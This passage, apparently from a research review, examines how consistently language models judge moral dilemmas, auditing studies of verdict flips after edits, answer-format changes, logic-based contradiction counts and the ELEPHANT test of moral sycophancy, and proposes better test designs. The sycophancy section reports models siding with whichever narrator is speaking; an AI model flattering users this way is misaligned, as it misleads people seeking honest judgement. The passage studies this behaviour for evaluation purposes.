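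Few of the edits reversed the moral verdict. People's average rating changed sign for 8 of the 30 items, and it ended up more than a point from zero for only 4 of those. For 11 items, the average for the edited version was within a point of zero, which is reasonable for behaviour that is harmless or makes no sense. GPT-4o-mini's average never changed sign.

Other edits turned the story into nonsense. One person closes a lift door on "an elderly mosquito", another stops his wife from meeting aliens, and a third offers to help a neighbour paint his dog. It is unclear what rating a good judge should give these, and some of the 2.20-point shift in human ratings may reflect confusion. Edits can also look like typing errors. When "to shame him" became "to shave him" in a story about a man who cuts off an elder's beard, a reader might reasonably have taken "shave" for a typo, just as "pharmcy" obviously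 meant "pharmacy". But the instructions had warned both people and models that odd wording was deliberate, which weakens the case for reading it that way.

Schröder and colleagues argue that the models responded to similar wording rather than similar meaning, and that the original items may have been in their training data or close to it. The marathon item fits this explanation. The evidence is strongest for the two OpenAI models. After correction for multiple comparisons, Llama's and Centaur's ratings of the original and edited versions were not significantly more alike than people's were. All four models are now out of date, and Schröder and colleagues note that larger models confuse opposites less often than small ones. These results therefore don't show whether a current model would make GPT-4o-mini's mistake about the marathon, or a similar one about a less obvious edit.

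Some evidence from models' internal activity suggests that they can respond to familiar words as if they were moral content. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, examined 14 open models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. They found that the patterns of internal activity that distinguish moral prompts from neutral ones mostly responded to the word "morally" in the prompt, and much less to what the phrase was about. The models could still usually identify the subject. When asked what kind of matter a phrase concerned, such as morals, manners or prudence, they gave the highest probability to the right standard between 81% and 92% of the time.

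They also checked the test material unusually carefully. Five people rated pairs of phrases without knowing which category each had been written for, and the researchers kept only the 227 of 242 pairs for which at least four raters confirmed the intended difference. A tester could use the same procedure to decide which edits to a dilemma are irrelevant.

### Both faults at once

A model can be both too easily swayed and too rigid, because the two faults concern different edits. Suppose a model changes its verdict on 20% of irrelevant edits and on 20% of edits that should change it. That is too often for the first set and far too seldom for the second, and the model is just as likely to change its verdict when an edit is irrelevant as when it matters.

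The studies suggest that models from 2024 and 2025 responded, to some degree, too much to irrelevant details and too little to relevant ones. Llama-3.2-3B lost 20 points on clear dilemmas because of neutral stories, while the much larger Llama-3.1-70B moved about half as far as people when the meaning of a sentence changed. These results don't show both faults in one model, and none of the four studies with detailed results ran both kinds of test on the same models. GPT-4o-mini was tested in two of the four, with quite different results. In Contextual MoralChoice, its responses to vivid suffering had one of the stronger correlations with people's (0.50), but it barely responded to Schröder and colleagues' edits. Contextual MoralChoice states the relevant fact openly, often in a phrase of its own, whereas Schröder and colleagues made a less obvious change inside a sentence that the model may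 have seen many times.

An invariance test alone can't detect rigidity, because a model that ignored the case completely would pass it perfectly. Gemma-3-270M, the smallest model in Shaw and colleagues' comparison, scored 48.6% on the clear dilemmas without a story and between 49.4% and 49.7% with one. Only GPT-4.1's score changed as little. But the researchers averaged results over both orders of the options, so a model that always answered "A" would score exactly 50%. Gemma-3-270M stayed close to that score, so its answers probably depended little on the content of the dilemmas.

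Kilov and colleagues similarly note that a model that gave the same generic list of moral features for every dilemma in MORPH-1K would appear perfectly invariant. Their floor, the similarity score for pairs of *unrelated* dilemmas, partly guards against this, because such a model would also score 1 there, leaving no gap between the two scores. The gap is therefore more informative than the similarity score itself. Qwen 3.6 Plus had one of the higher similarity scores, at 0.85, but also the highest floor, so its gap was among the smallest.

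Flip rates need the same kind of comparison. Without a story, GPT-4.1 gave an average probability of 87% to the verdict that the narrator of a Reddit post was not at fault and the other party was. If its verdicts on two different posts were independent draws from its overall distribution, they would agree about 77% of the time, so replacing a post with an unrelated one would change the verdict only about 23% of the time. A flip rate of 5% after a small edit is therefore less impressive than it would be if replacing the post always changed the verdict.

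## When do consistency benchmarks penalise sound judgement?

A changed verdict should count against a model only if the edit left the case morally the same. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva print examples of all 11 of their edits to the Reddit posts, so readers can check whether those edits meet this condition. The examples come from posts on which at least three of the four models changed their verdict, while the flip rates cover every post and all four models.

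| Edit | Example | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial detail changed | A talk about an inheritance now happens "while we were having breakfast" | 6.9% |
| Sentence removed | A post about body image loses the narrator's height, age and weight | 7.9% |
| Idle detail added | "The weather that day was unusually warm for the season" | 8.1% |
| Friends support the narrator | "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 9.1% |
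| Narrator feels guilty | "I feel like I messed up here" | 10.5% |
| Other party has a history | "This is just how she always acts" | 10.6% |
| Narrator feels justified | "I don't think I did anything wrong here" | 11.0% |
| Friends blame the narrator | "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 11.6% |
| Narrator has a history | "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way" | 12.1% |
| First-person retelling | "Am I at fault" replaces the forum's "AITA" | 21.3% |
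| Third-person retelling | "The main person" replaces "I" | 27.3% |

The three edits at the top, called surface edits, changed 7.5% of verdicts on average. The six added lines changed 10.8%, and the two retellings changed 24.3%. The retellings clearly had an effect, but the surface edits had little or none, since their rate lies within the models' noise floors of about 4% to 13%.

### Added lines

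In the example, the narrator has rejected a husband's choice of gift. The added line, "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way", describes earlier conduct, and then gives a motive by saying this happens "when my expectations aren't perfectly met". Someone who would excuse the reaction once could reasonably stop excusing it after learning this.

"This is just how she always acts" also describes conduct, here a mother-in-law's, but the speaker is quarrelling with her. A reader should give it less weight than an admission, because people seldom invent stories that make themselves look bad.

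The two lines about friends are evidence of unequal strength. Suppose, with invented figures, that friends who hear only the narrator's side approve 90% of the time if he behaved well and 60% of the time if he behaved badly. Their approval multiplies the odds that he behaved well by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Their disapproval multiplies the odds that he behaved badly by 0.4/0.1, or 4. A good reasoner should therefore respond more to critical friends than to supportive ones, and the models did. The line about critical friends raised the share of verdicts blaming the narrator alone by 4.3 percentage points, the largest such shift. (Most verdicts already cleared the narrator, so supportive friends also had less room to change anything.)

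Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that the added lines may be evidence, but their overall flip rate of 12.4% for edits to the posts combines these lines with the other edits.

The lines about the narrator's feelings are harder to judge. In one post, a man is making tea when his girlfriend, who gets severe anxiety from caffeine, asks for a cup of Earl Grey. He asks whether she is sure and tries to change her mind, and she feels judged. Three of the four models said nobody was at fault. After the edit replaced his closing question about whether he was wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models blamed him alone.

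He said the same thing over the tea in both versions. His confidence might hint that he was pushier than he admits, since he can't see why she is upset. But that hint seems too weak to move a reader from blaming nobody to blaming him alone, unless the reader was already close to doing so.

In other posts, this edit removed facts as well as adding an attitude. The editing model had instructions to delete anything that contradicted the new line, and in one example it deleted "I felt bad for blowing up". Readers then don't learn of the narrator's remorse, and perhaps not of the outburst either if the post doesn't mention it elsewhere. Remorse is relevant to how harshly to judge a person, though it doesn't make the outburst any better.

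The reviewers' check can't show which of these edits are fair. Both reviewers found that every post preserved the core conflict, but a post with a new line about the narrator's history also preserves it, because the quarrel is still about the same gift. Their agreement about which edits had introduced unintended changes was no better than chance.

Even a surface edit can remove evidence. The editing model had to delete a sentence of background, and it deleted the one giving the narrator's height, age and weight. These details would be irrelevant in most quarrels, but this post is about body image, and whether a remark about somebody's weight is kind, tactless or cruel may depend on what she weighs. At least three models changed their verdict after this edit, and we can't call that a fault without the full post.

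### Retelling the story

As in the flatmate story, a neutral retelling can give a reader less reason to suspect omissions. The third-person edit also loses small facts. In the printed example, it changed "his old gaming chair" to "an old gaming chair" and "my ex" to "their partner". One of the two had given the other the chair, so whose it had been and whether they were still together could easily matter.

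This defence doesn't extend to the first-person retelling, in which the same narrator tells the story as "I". The edit mainly removes references to Reddit and the forum's slang, yet it changed 21.3% of verdicts. So most of the effect of retelling may be unrelated to whose account it seems to be.

But the question also changed. Posters on the forum "Am I the Asshole?" ask the question in its name, whereas the retold posts end by asking whether the narrator is at fault, and the answer labels change to match. These questions can have different answers. The man who forgot to wake his flatmate was at fault because he had been asked to, but few people would call him an asshole for it. Conversely, someone can be within his rights and still be an asshole. A model that judges the forgetful man to be at fault but not an asshole has not contradicted itself.

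The direction of the changes gives some evidence of whether the models were allowing for self-serving omissions. If they were, a neutral retelling should make them trust the account more and blame the narrator less. Under "presentation", which by its size must cover the two retellings, van Nuenen and Sachdeva count 1,852 verdicts that moved towards blaming the narrator and 1,254 that moved towards clearing him. This is the opposite of the expected pattern, and would fit models that are more lenient towards a narrator who is talking to them. But the count combines the two retellings, and more verdicts cleared the narrator to begin with, so more of them could move towards blame.

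Van Nuenen and Sachdeva argue that a verdict should depend on what people did, and that it is unfair for it to depend on how skilfully they present themselves. This is a strong reason to worry about these changes, whatever their cause. People who take a quarrel to a chatbot often describe it in plain words and ask whether they were wrong. If knowing how posts on a particular forum usually sound would have got them a different answer, the verdict depended on something irrelevant. This is a good argument against responding to style, but it doesn't show that a reader should ignore what the style reveals, or that the two questions mean the same.

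Flips also cluster in cases where the model was already wavering. To measure this, the researchers asked each model for 15 answers to each of 200 unedited posts and calculated the *normalized entropy*, which is 0 if all the answers agree and 1 if they are spread evenly over the five labels:

$$NE = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} p_k \log p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of answers with label $k$. If 12 answers clear the narrator and 3 blame him, the entropy is about 0.31. The predicted flip rate was 15–25% for posts with an entropy of 0.05 and 35–55% for posts with an entropy of 0.4. Some of these flips are due to chance, and some may reflect finely balanced dilemmas, which none of the five labels fits.

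### Changing the answer format

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also kept the posts the same and changed how they asked for the verdict. Normally the model gave its label and then explained it. When they asked for the explanation first, 22.8% of verdicts changed. When they moved the task description into the standing instructions that precede the question, 22.5% changed. When they sent only the post, with no task or labels, 55.0% changed.

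They conclude that the answer format matters more than any edit to the story. The ranking is plausible, but the margin is uncertain because the samples differ. For the format test they used 100 unedited posts, 25 for each of four verdicts. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blame the other party, and models change that verdict least often. The format test therefore contains an unusually large share of unstable cases, and repeating the identical prompt on those 100 posts would probably also have produced more flips than usual.

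Moving the instructions adds no fact about the quarrel, so a good judge would give the same verdict. GPT-4.1 changed 39% of its verdicts after the move, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 11%. The label definitions in the printed prompts also became shorter when they moved, which might explain a few changes, but hardly 39%. Such changes are a fault even if all the model's original verdicts were correct, because the changed verdicts would then be wrong.

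Models that reason at length before answering were barely more consistent than those that don't. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under all three labelled formats on 67.8% of cases without extended reasoning and 69.2% with it. For DeepSeek, the figures were 58.6% for the standard model and 61.3% for R1, its reasoning version. These small differences make it less likely that asking for the explanation first changes verdicts by making a model think longer and correct hasty answers.

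The 55% for posts without instructions is the least reliable figure, because the second model sorted the free replies into labels. On a validation sample that included extra ambiguous replies, this classifier agreed with one human reader 47.5% of the time and with the other 55.9%, while the two humans agreed with each other 67.8% of the time. Many of the flips could be classification errors.

The classifier was much better at deciding whether a reply blamed the narrator at all. Only 9.2% of free replies blamed the narrator alone, compared with 38.2% under the normal prompt. Someone who describes a quarrel may want practical help more than a ruling, so a tactful adviser could leave blame out of her reply. But if the narrator asks her directly whether he was wrong, and she thinks he was, she should not tell him he did nothing wrong.

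Reversing the order of two options is a simpler change, because the question and the labels stay the same. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) reports that a small model, Gemma-4 4B, changed its choice in 14.3% of the harder MoralChoice dilemmas when the options were reversed. Sampling accounts for some of these changes, but any effect of the order itself is a fault in the model.

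### Three prompts, one dilemma

The cleanest test of consistency would be to ask the same question in different words. SaGE, a test from 2024, does this and uses a measure called Semantic Graph Entropy to score how far a model's answers diverge. *Incoherent by Design* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) cites it as showing that even leading models gave divergent answers to moral questions with the same meaning. If the paraphrases preserve the meaning, opposite verdicts are a fault, though answers may also differ in wording or emphasis without disagreeing.

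Nokhiz and colleagues' own test is less clean. They wrote four scenarios. In one, a woman with late-stage dementia wakes each morning asking for her husband, who died five years ago, and her child tells her he is at the grocery store. The others concern how to divide a library budget, whether a hospital should fund palliative care for 10 dying children or screening that would save 50 adults a year, and whether to dismiss a remorseful employee.

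For each scenario they wrote three prompts about duties, to reflect deontology (which judges acts by moral rules), three about consequences, to reflect utilitarianism, and three about character, to reflect virtue ethics. Each prompt consisted of the scenario, a sentence or so of argument, and the question "Is this morally correct?" They put the 36 prompts to three fairly small open models, GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Human annotators and software agents built on Google's Gemini then translated the answers into formulas of modal logic, which can express what must, may or ought to be so. The researchers compared each pair of answers within a set of three and counted the contradictions.

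The study's headline contradiction rate of up to 78% comes from one scenario, the dementia case, where 7 of the 9 pairs were contradictory under the prompts about duty. Across the whole study, the tables imply 19 contradictions in 108 pairs, or about 18%.

The paper describes the prompts in a set as morally equivalent, and elsewhere as reflecting "slightly different moral tensions". The three dementia prompts differ in the argument they add and in the act they ask about. One adds that lying violates a universal duty to tell the truth. The other two add that telling the truth puts a rigid rule above the mother's wellbeing. All three end with "Is this morally correct?", but "this" refers to the lie in the first prompt and to telling the truth in the others. A model that consistently approves of the lie therefore has to answer yes to the first and no to the other two.

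GPT-OSS approved of the lie all three times. Nokhiz and colleagues still counted two contradictions, because in one answer a strict Kantian ethic condemns any lie, while in another Kantian ethics can permit one when the patient has lost her capacity to understand. At most, the answers are inconsistent about what Kantian ethics permits. One of the two contradictions also depends on the researchers' assumption that "strict deontology" and "Kantian deontology" are the same.

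Llama's three answers counted as contradicting one another in every pair. It wrote that the morality of the choice depends on motivations and consequences, then that it depends on weighing honesty against harm, and then that it depends on motivations and the mother's needs. In the translation, "depends on" became "if and only if". With $M$ for "the choice is morally correct" and $A$ and $B$ for two of these considerations, the formulas are

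$$M \leftrightarrow A \qquad\text{and}\qquad M \leftrightarrow B$$

Together the formulas imply $A \leftrightarrow B$, which the researchers treat as a conflict because $A$ and $B$ mean different things. But the formulas don't contradict each other, since they all hold if $M$, $A$ and $B$ are true. The translation is also wrong, because someone who says that the picnic depends on the weather, and later that it depends on whether Ana can bring the food, has named two compatible conditions.

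Mistral's two supposed contradictions are also unconvincing. In the first pair, respecting the mother's right to the truth is "essential" in one answer, and telling her the truth "may be seen as an ethical duty" in the other, which is a more cautious version of the same view. The second pair sets a universal duty of honesty against the view that the answer depends on individual values, but one of the two answers contains both ideas.

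So none of the seven contradictions behind the 78% is a change of verdict about the lie. The other sets are more mixed:

| Scenario and prompts | Model | Pairs counted | What the answers favour | Pairs that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia, duty | All three | 7 of 9 | GPT-OSS defends the lie each time, and the others leave the question open each time | 0 |
| Hospital, duty | Llama | 2 of 3 | Screening in two answers, the children in the third | 2 |
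| Dementia, consequences | GPT-OSS | 1 of 3 | Allowing the lie in some circumstances, then telling the truth | 1 |
| Library, consequences | Llama | 1 of 3 | Small branches, then a policy that serves every branch | 0 |
| Employee, consequences | GPT-OSS | 2 of 3 | Leniency in two answers, dismissal in the third | 1 |
| Library, duty | Llama | 0 of 3 | Busy branches in two answers, equal shares in the third | 2 that the count missed |

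Llama's answers about the hospital are a real reversal. According to one, funding the children's wing disregards the value of human life, but according to another, funding it respects the children's dignity, while focusing on screening reduces life to a calculation. The numbers are the same in every prompt, and although the arguments differ, Llama already had the information it needed to weigh both sides.

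GPT-OSS also reversed itself on the lie. Two of the prompts about consequences are much the same, since in both the truth would cause great suffering for no benefit. After one, the model treated the lie as permissible in some circumstances, but after the other it preferred the truth. By contrast, Nokhiz and colleagues rightly don't count its rejection of the lie under the remaining prompt as a contradiction. That prompt adds a risk that the mother will discover the deception and suffer more, which is a reason to reconsider.

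The same distinction matters in the employee case. In one prompt, keeping him would save his family from financial ruin, and in another it could lead to a breakdown in discipline. Anyone who judges by consequences should take this difference into account, so leniency after the first prompt is compatible with dismissal after the second. In the third prompt, dismissing him would secure safety and productivity for hundreds of workers. This favours dismissal at least as strongly as a possible breakdown in discipline does, yet GPT-OSS recommended leniency, which conflicts with its answer to the second prompt.

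The library case shows the opposite error. Under the prompts about duty, Llama first judged that favouring busy branches was more defensible than equal shares. It then called equal shares the morally justifiable solution and said that expanding only the busy branches could amount to discrimination. Nokhiz and colleagues recorded no contradiction. Only the prompt for the second answer mentions rural and marginalised users, which might excuse the change. But Llama had already discussed unequal access in its first answer and used it to argue for the busy branches.

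Comparing answers only within each school of ethics also hides an inconsistency. The researchers didn't count disagreement between schools because they expected it. But they deliberately left the schools' names out of the prompts, so they never asked a model to answer as a utilitarian. GPT-OSS defended the lie under all three prompts about duty and rejected it under two of the three about consequences, which is nearly the reverse of what the schools would suggest. One of those two prompts adds no new risk that would justify the change.

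Even the surviving contradictions don't show that wording was the cause. The study collected only one answer per prompt, so we can't know how often a model would have reversed itself on identical text. Nokhiz and colleagues acknowledge that their translation into logic may lose nuance and that their prompts may contain unintended cues. The audit suggests that both problems are serious enough to undermine the headline figure, but in several cases Nokhiz and colleagues are right to worry that models give firm and incompatible moral advice.

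### Hearing each side

ELEPHANT, which Myra Cheng and colleagues published in 2025, tests consistency differently, by giving a model each side's account of a conflict in turn. If the model sides with the narrator both times, the test counts this as moral *sycophancy*, meaning that the model tells users what they would like to hear. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva report that models did this in nearly half of the Reddit cases. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found a rate of 45.3% for Gemma-4 4B on 1,391 posts.

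Whether a model is wrong to change its verdict when the narrator changes depends on what the two accounts contain. Suppose a man asked his flatmate to wake him for an interview. The flatmate had a bad night and forgot, and the man missed the interview and shouted at him. If both accounts include all these facts and differ only in who says "I", a model that tells each narrator the other is to blame has reached opposite conclusions from the same facts.

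Favourable answers to both sides of a dispute can still be compatible if the two sides ask different questions. One man may ask whether he was wrong to forget, and the other whether he was wrong to shout. A judge who thinks an honest lapse and a moment's anger are both forgivable can reassure both men. She contradicts herself only if she tells each man that the other alone was at fault.

Now suppose that each account is what that party would really have written, with his own omissions. A judge who hears one account at a time has different evidence each time, and she may be right to side with both narrators. To see how often, assume that exactly one party is in the wrong. Someone in the right tells a story that clears him 95% of the time. Someone in the wrong manages it 60% of the time, by leaving things out. If the judge had no prior view, then after a story that clears its narrator, the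 chance that he is in the right is

$$\frac{0.95}{0.95+0.60}\approx 0.61$$

The judge should side with the narrator, though without much confidence. If the two parties independently choose what to tell, both accounts will clear their narrators in 0.95 × 0.60, or 57%, of conflicts. With these invented figures, a judge who reasoned perfectly from each account would side with both parties more often than the models did.

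The defence has limits. At 61% confidence, the adviser should tell the narrator that she has heard only his side and what might change her mind. She can reasonably say "On what you've told me, you weren't wrong" to both men, because each answer depends on a different account. "You did nothing wrong and he owes you an apology" is too confident for either. If both flatmates hear that, each can cite her endorsement against the other, and she has made the quarrel worse. A test that records only whose side the model took can't distinguish these replies.

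A lower score on this test isn't always an improvement, either. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues reduced the rate from 45.3% to 26.8% by putting four carefully chosen examples in the prompt. But the model then called 32 of 587 clear-cut dilemmas irresolvable, up from 5, and accepted the user's framing of the problem in 29.0% of posts, up from 5.2%, which is another way of taking the narrator's side.

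### Faults, defensible answers and undecidable cases

| Finding | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that change with option order or the position of the instructions, beyond chance | Clear fault | Neither change bears on the case |
| Llama's reversals on the hospital, and GPT-OSS's on the lie when the stated consequences match | Clear fault, from an unknown cause | The facts stay the same, but the model answered each prompt only once |
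| Telling both parties, from the same facts, that the other alone is to blame | Clear fault | Both verdicts can't be true |
| More blame after a narrator admits a history or reports critical friends | Defensible | The line adds evidence |
| Leniency when dismissal would ruin a family, dismissal when leniency would harm discipline | Defensible | The stated consequences differ |
| The seven contradictions about the dementia case | Defensible | The verdicts agree or stay open |
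| Blaming the tea-maker once he says he did nothing wrong | Undecidable | It depends on how close the reader already was to blaming him |
| Changed verdicts after a first-person or third-person retelling | Undecidable | The question and the labels changed along with the voice |
| Siding with both narrators when their accounts may differ | Undecidable | It depends on what each account leaves out and how firmly the model answers |

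Undecidable cases make up a large share of the flips. Of the 15,016 flips that van Nuenen and Sachdeva counted after editing the posts, 48% followed one of the six added lines, which give a reader some reason to reconsider, and 38% followed a retelling. About 14% followed surface edits, where a changed verdict would usually be a fault, but the models changed their verdicts nearly as often on unedited posts as they did after surface edits.

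## How can a test tell framing from context?

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva could have classified many of the verdict flips that followed an added line as effects of framing or of context by asking people what each line conveyed before asking models for verdicts. A test can include this check and several others from the start, and some of the methods date from 2020.

### Borrowing from software testing

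Programmers often have to test software without knowing the right output. A tester may not know the sine of 37 degrees, but she knows it equals the sine of 143 degrees, so a program that gives two different answers has a fault. Software engineers call this a metamorphic test. The rule that like cases should get like verdicts allows the same kind of test in ethics.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to programs that process language. Its method, CheckList, has three types of test. A minimum functionality test uses simple examples with known answers. For instance, a program that rates the mood of a text should rate "I despised that aircraft" as negative. An invariance test might replace "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline and check that the rating stays the same. A directional expectation test is a sensitivity test with a stated direction. One such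 test adds "You are lame" to the tweet and checks that the rating does not become more positive.

The testers reported the failure rates for each kind of test separately, since a program can pass one kind and fail another. Google's commercial program passed every simple test of how it handled names, but changed its rating of 20.8% of tweets when the testers changed the location. When they added an insult, its rating became noticeably more positive for 34.6% of tweets. Racharak's *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) cites the method as a forerunner of tests for models that learn a task from examples in their prompt.

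In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts slightly edit items from ten datasets, usually so that the right answer changed. For instance, one caption correctly describes a picture of two dogs face to face, and replacing "dogs" with "cats" makes it false. A model earns credit for a contrast set only if it gets every item in it right. Models scored much lower on these sets than on the original tests, by up to 25%. Gardner and colleagues warn that such a test can show that a model's decision boundary is wrong but can't confirm that it is right, since nobody can write every nearby case. The same limit applies to tests of moral judgement.

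### A benchmark with known answers

Some framing tests can also use an answer key. In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) had experts decide the right answers to 756 cases in law, finance, medicine and simulated robotics, then asked about each case in many ways. In one legal case, somebody writes a post asking which office to file against when suing a national chain whose local branch has closed. The experts classified this as a question about courts, not consumer rights. The benchmark's questions include "Is this a courts question?", "Is this a consumer question?" and "This is not a courts question, correct?" The wording may reveal what the person asking suspects, but the model is given the whole post and can check the answer against it.

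In the multiple-choice format, the nine open models scored 70–90% when the question named the right option, 55–62% when it named none and 48–62% when it named a wrong one. The yes-or-no results look worse, with average accuracy of 52–61% and no model answering every question about any single case correctly. Kim and colleagues conclude that moderate accuracy can hide a near-total lack of consistency.

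The zeros are less striking than they look. Half of the yes-or-no questions have the answer "yes", so a model that always said "yes" would score 50%, and these models did only slightly better. There were also about 63 questions per case, and a model that got 99% of them right, with random errors, would answer all 63 correctly in only 53% of cases. Kim and colleagues calculated the results random errors would produce, and in multiple choice the models did far better. For example, Phi-4 withstood every question pushing a wrong option in 46.6% of cases, against a prediction of about 1%, because its mistakes were concentrated in particular cases.

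Rewording a question can change what it asks, even in a test with an answer key. If someone answers "No" to "This is not a courts question, correct?", he may mean that it is one or that it isn't. Another variant asks whether a post is a courts question "based on" the user's dissatisfaction with a shop that closed. The answer in the key is no, because that is a bad reason for the classification, but a model that answers yes may just be agreeing with the experts that the post is about courts. A moral test has the same problem and no answer key, so the tester should check whether the two wordings in each pair ask the same question before she uses them.

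### Ask separate readers what they infer

Of the two descriptions of Tom's debt, "Tom has paid back £200 of the £600 that his sister lent him" leaves open whether she has let him off the rest, while "Tom still owes his sister £400" rules that out. To find out whether this difference matters, a tester gives one group of people the first version and another group the second. The tester asks each group what they think happened, including whether the sister still expects the money, but doesn't ask whether Tom behaved badly.

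Each person should see only one version, because a model normally receives only one. Comparing the two versions may also change how people read them, as Fisher suspected.

A small panel of readers will often miss real differences. Suppose that 20% of people who read one version think the sister has forgiven the debt, and 30% of those who read the other do. With 40 readers per version, the tester would find a statistically significant difference less than one time in five. She should therefore decide in advance how large a gap she can tolerate, and accept a pair only if the data rule out a larger gap. If the true rates are both 20% and she tolerates a gap of 15 percentage points, she needs about 120 readers per version to have an 80% chance of accepting the pair. If she tolerates 25 points, she needs about 45.

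When the inferences differ, she can sort the pairs with the three questions about an edit. She keeps a pair in the invariance test if a reader should ignore the difference, moves it to the sensitivity test if a reader should weigh the difference, and reports disputed pairs separately. She should discard a pair if the readers' answers vary too much to show what it conveys.

The panel shows what people infer, but the tester also has to judge whether the inference is reasonable. Suppose readers trust a narrator less when he has a foreign name. Their answers differ between the two versions, but the name is no evidence of dishonesty, so the pair belongs in the invariance test. CheckList similarly includes tests in which swapping people's names should change nothing.

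Testers should do all this sorting before any model answers. Gardner and colleagues advise against looking at a model's output while writing edits, because doing so biases the test towards that model's quirks. A tester who already knows which pairs a model failed will also be tempted to find excuses for the model, or to rule excuses out.

### Say who chose the wording, or state the facts

Screening can't remove every hint, and some hints work only if the reader believes somebody chose the words for a reason. The tester can remove that reason by telling the model that a coin toss decided which of two wordings of the story it received. If the model's verdicts differ without this notice but match with it, the model was probably responding to the hint. If the verdicts still differ with the notice, the hint doesn't justify the difference.

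The notice doesn't help when the versions leave different facts open, since a coin toss gives no information about whether Tom's sister has forgiven the debt. In that case, both versions should state the missing fact. This is also safer because it doesn't depend on the model treating the notice as true.

A tester can check whether an inference explains a changed verdict by stating the inference to the model as a fact, as Leong and colleagues did with people. She writes one neutral version of Tom's story, adds "his sister has let him off the rest" to one set of prompts and "his sister expects the rest" to another, and compares the verdicts. If the original wordings changed the model's verdict but these added facts don't, the inference is a poor explanation for the change.

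The tester should also keep the natural wordings. People who ask a chatbot about a quarrel don't spell out every fact, and a model that does well on complete descriptions may still infer too much from ordinary ones.

### Pair each rewording with a real change

Every case in the invariance test should also appear in a sensitivity test. Marta's story could appear once with its opening clauses reordered and once with the line about her history. The second version catches a model that passes the invariance test by ignoring the story.

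Before running the test, the tester predicts the direction of the change. For most edits, she should predict only that the verdict will not move the wrong way, just as CheckList requires only that a rating not become more positive. Here she would predict that Marta's history will not make the model blame Marta less. She can't require the verdict to change, since the model may have condemned Marta from the start. She can require a reversal if every serious view agrees that a new fact should reverse the verdict, as might be the case if the "stranger" was one of the six patients and took his own dose.

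It helps to include both an edit that should make the judgement harsher and one that should make it milder. A model that becomes harsher whenever a prompt gets longer would pass a test that only added reasons to blame Marta, but it would fail one that added a call from the sixth patient saying that she no longer needed her dose. The irrelevant edit should be about as long as the relevant ones and sit in the same place, so that the tester is comparing their content.

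Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's five labels can't record a small change in blame. The tester can get a finer measure by asking the same question many times and recording how often the model blames Marta, or by asking for a rating on a scale.

### Compare with chance, but don't just subtract it

The rates of chance flips and real flips don't simply add up, so subtracting a noise floor of 4% from a flip rate of 9% doesn't show that wording changed 5% of the verdicts.

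Suppose a model's verdict is that Marta was wrong in 60% of its answers to the original story and in all of its answers to an edited one. If we draw one answer from each, they disagree 40% of the time. If we draw two answers from the original, they disagree 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48% of the time. Subtracting this second rate, the floor, from the first gives −8 points, though the edit raised the probability of a "wrong" verdict by 40 points.

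The subtraction works if the tester has a model of the noise. Let $p$ be the probability that the model says "wrong" about the original and $q$ the probability for the edited version. Assume that there are only two verdicts and that each answer is independent of the others. The chance that one answer from each version disagrees, minus the average of the two versions' own floors, is then

$$\big[p(1-q)+q(1-p)\big]-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[2p(1-p)+2q(1-q)\big]=(p-q)^2$$

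In the example, this is 0.40 − ½(0.48 + 0) = 0.16, the square of the 40-point shift. The tester therefore has to measure the floor on both versions, and the result is the square of the change in probability, not the share of verdicts that the wording changed.

A tester who can collect repeated answers to each version doesn't need the flip rate. If the model says "wrong" in 12 of 20 answers to the original and 18 of 20 to the edited version, she can compare the two shares directly. To see how easily chance could produce the gap, she pools the 40 answers, splits them at random into two groups of 20, and repeats this many times. In about 6% of the splits, the groups will differ by at least as much as the real ones. A 30-point gap in one pair is therefore weak evidence of a real effect, but the same gap across many pairs would be strong evidence.

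### Let the model decline to choose

The model should also be able to answer that either verdict is defensible, as in the case of Sartre's student, or that the verdict depends on a fact the story leaves out, which it should have to name. If it answers that the verdict depends on whether Tom's sister wants the money back, the tester can tell it that she does in one prompt and that she doesn't in another, and check whether the verdicts differ as they should. CheckList allows for more than one defensible answer in a simpler way, by counting either "positive" or "neutral" as a correct rating of "The food is not poor".

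These answers also make it easier to see how serious a change is. A change from "wrong" to "not wrong" reverses the judgement, while a change from "wrong" to "either is defensible" only makes it less certain. The second may still be a fault, but it is a smaller one, so the tester should count the two separately.

A model may use the extra answers to avoid every hard question. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found that examples in the prompt can greatly affect how often this happens. Gemma-4 4B called 5 of 587 clear-cut dilemmas irresolvable with no examples, and 103 with four examples that the researchers had picked at random. The test should therefore include clear cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run driver, and count a refusal to choose in those cases as an error.

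### Report consistency and quality separately

The best reason for keeping the scores apart comes from De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues at Google DeepMind. In October 2026 they reported that they had trained Gemma-4 4B to argue well, in an attempt to make it a better moral judge. Its verdicts became more consistent, but on their other measures its judgement stayed about the same or got worse.

A larger model first extracted 185 dilemmas from four novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Crime and Punishment*, and translated each into logic. A program then checked that the situation $P$ is compatible with each of the two duties, $D_1$ and $D_2$, alone but not with both together. For example, a man can steal bread to feed a starving child or obey the law, but he can't do both. The 156 dilemmas that passed offered no easy compromise. The check couldn't show which duty matters more, because the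 translation treats both as absolute.

During training, the model answered each dilemma eight times from the standpoint of one of five ethical theories, such as utilitarianism or care ethics. It then acted as judge and compared all 28 pairs of its own answers, once in each order. If reversing the order changed its preference, the researchers counted the pair as a tie. From the wins, losses and ties they calculated a strength $s_i$ for each answer, and subtracted a penalty for being longer than the others:

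$$r_i = s_i - 0.3\,\frac{\ell_i-\mu}{\sigma} \qquad\qquad A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{7}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j$$

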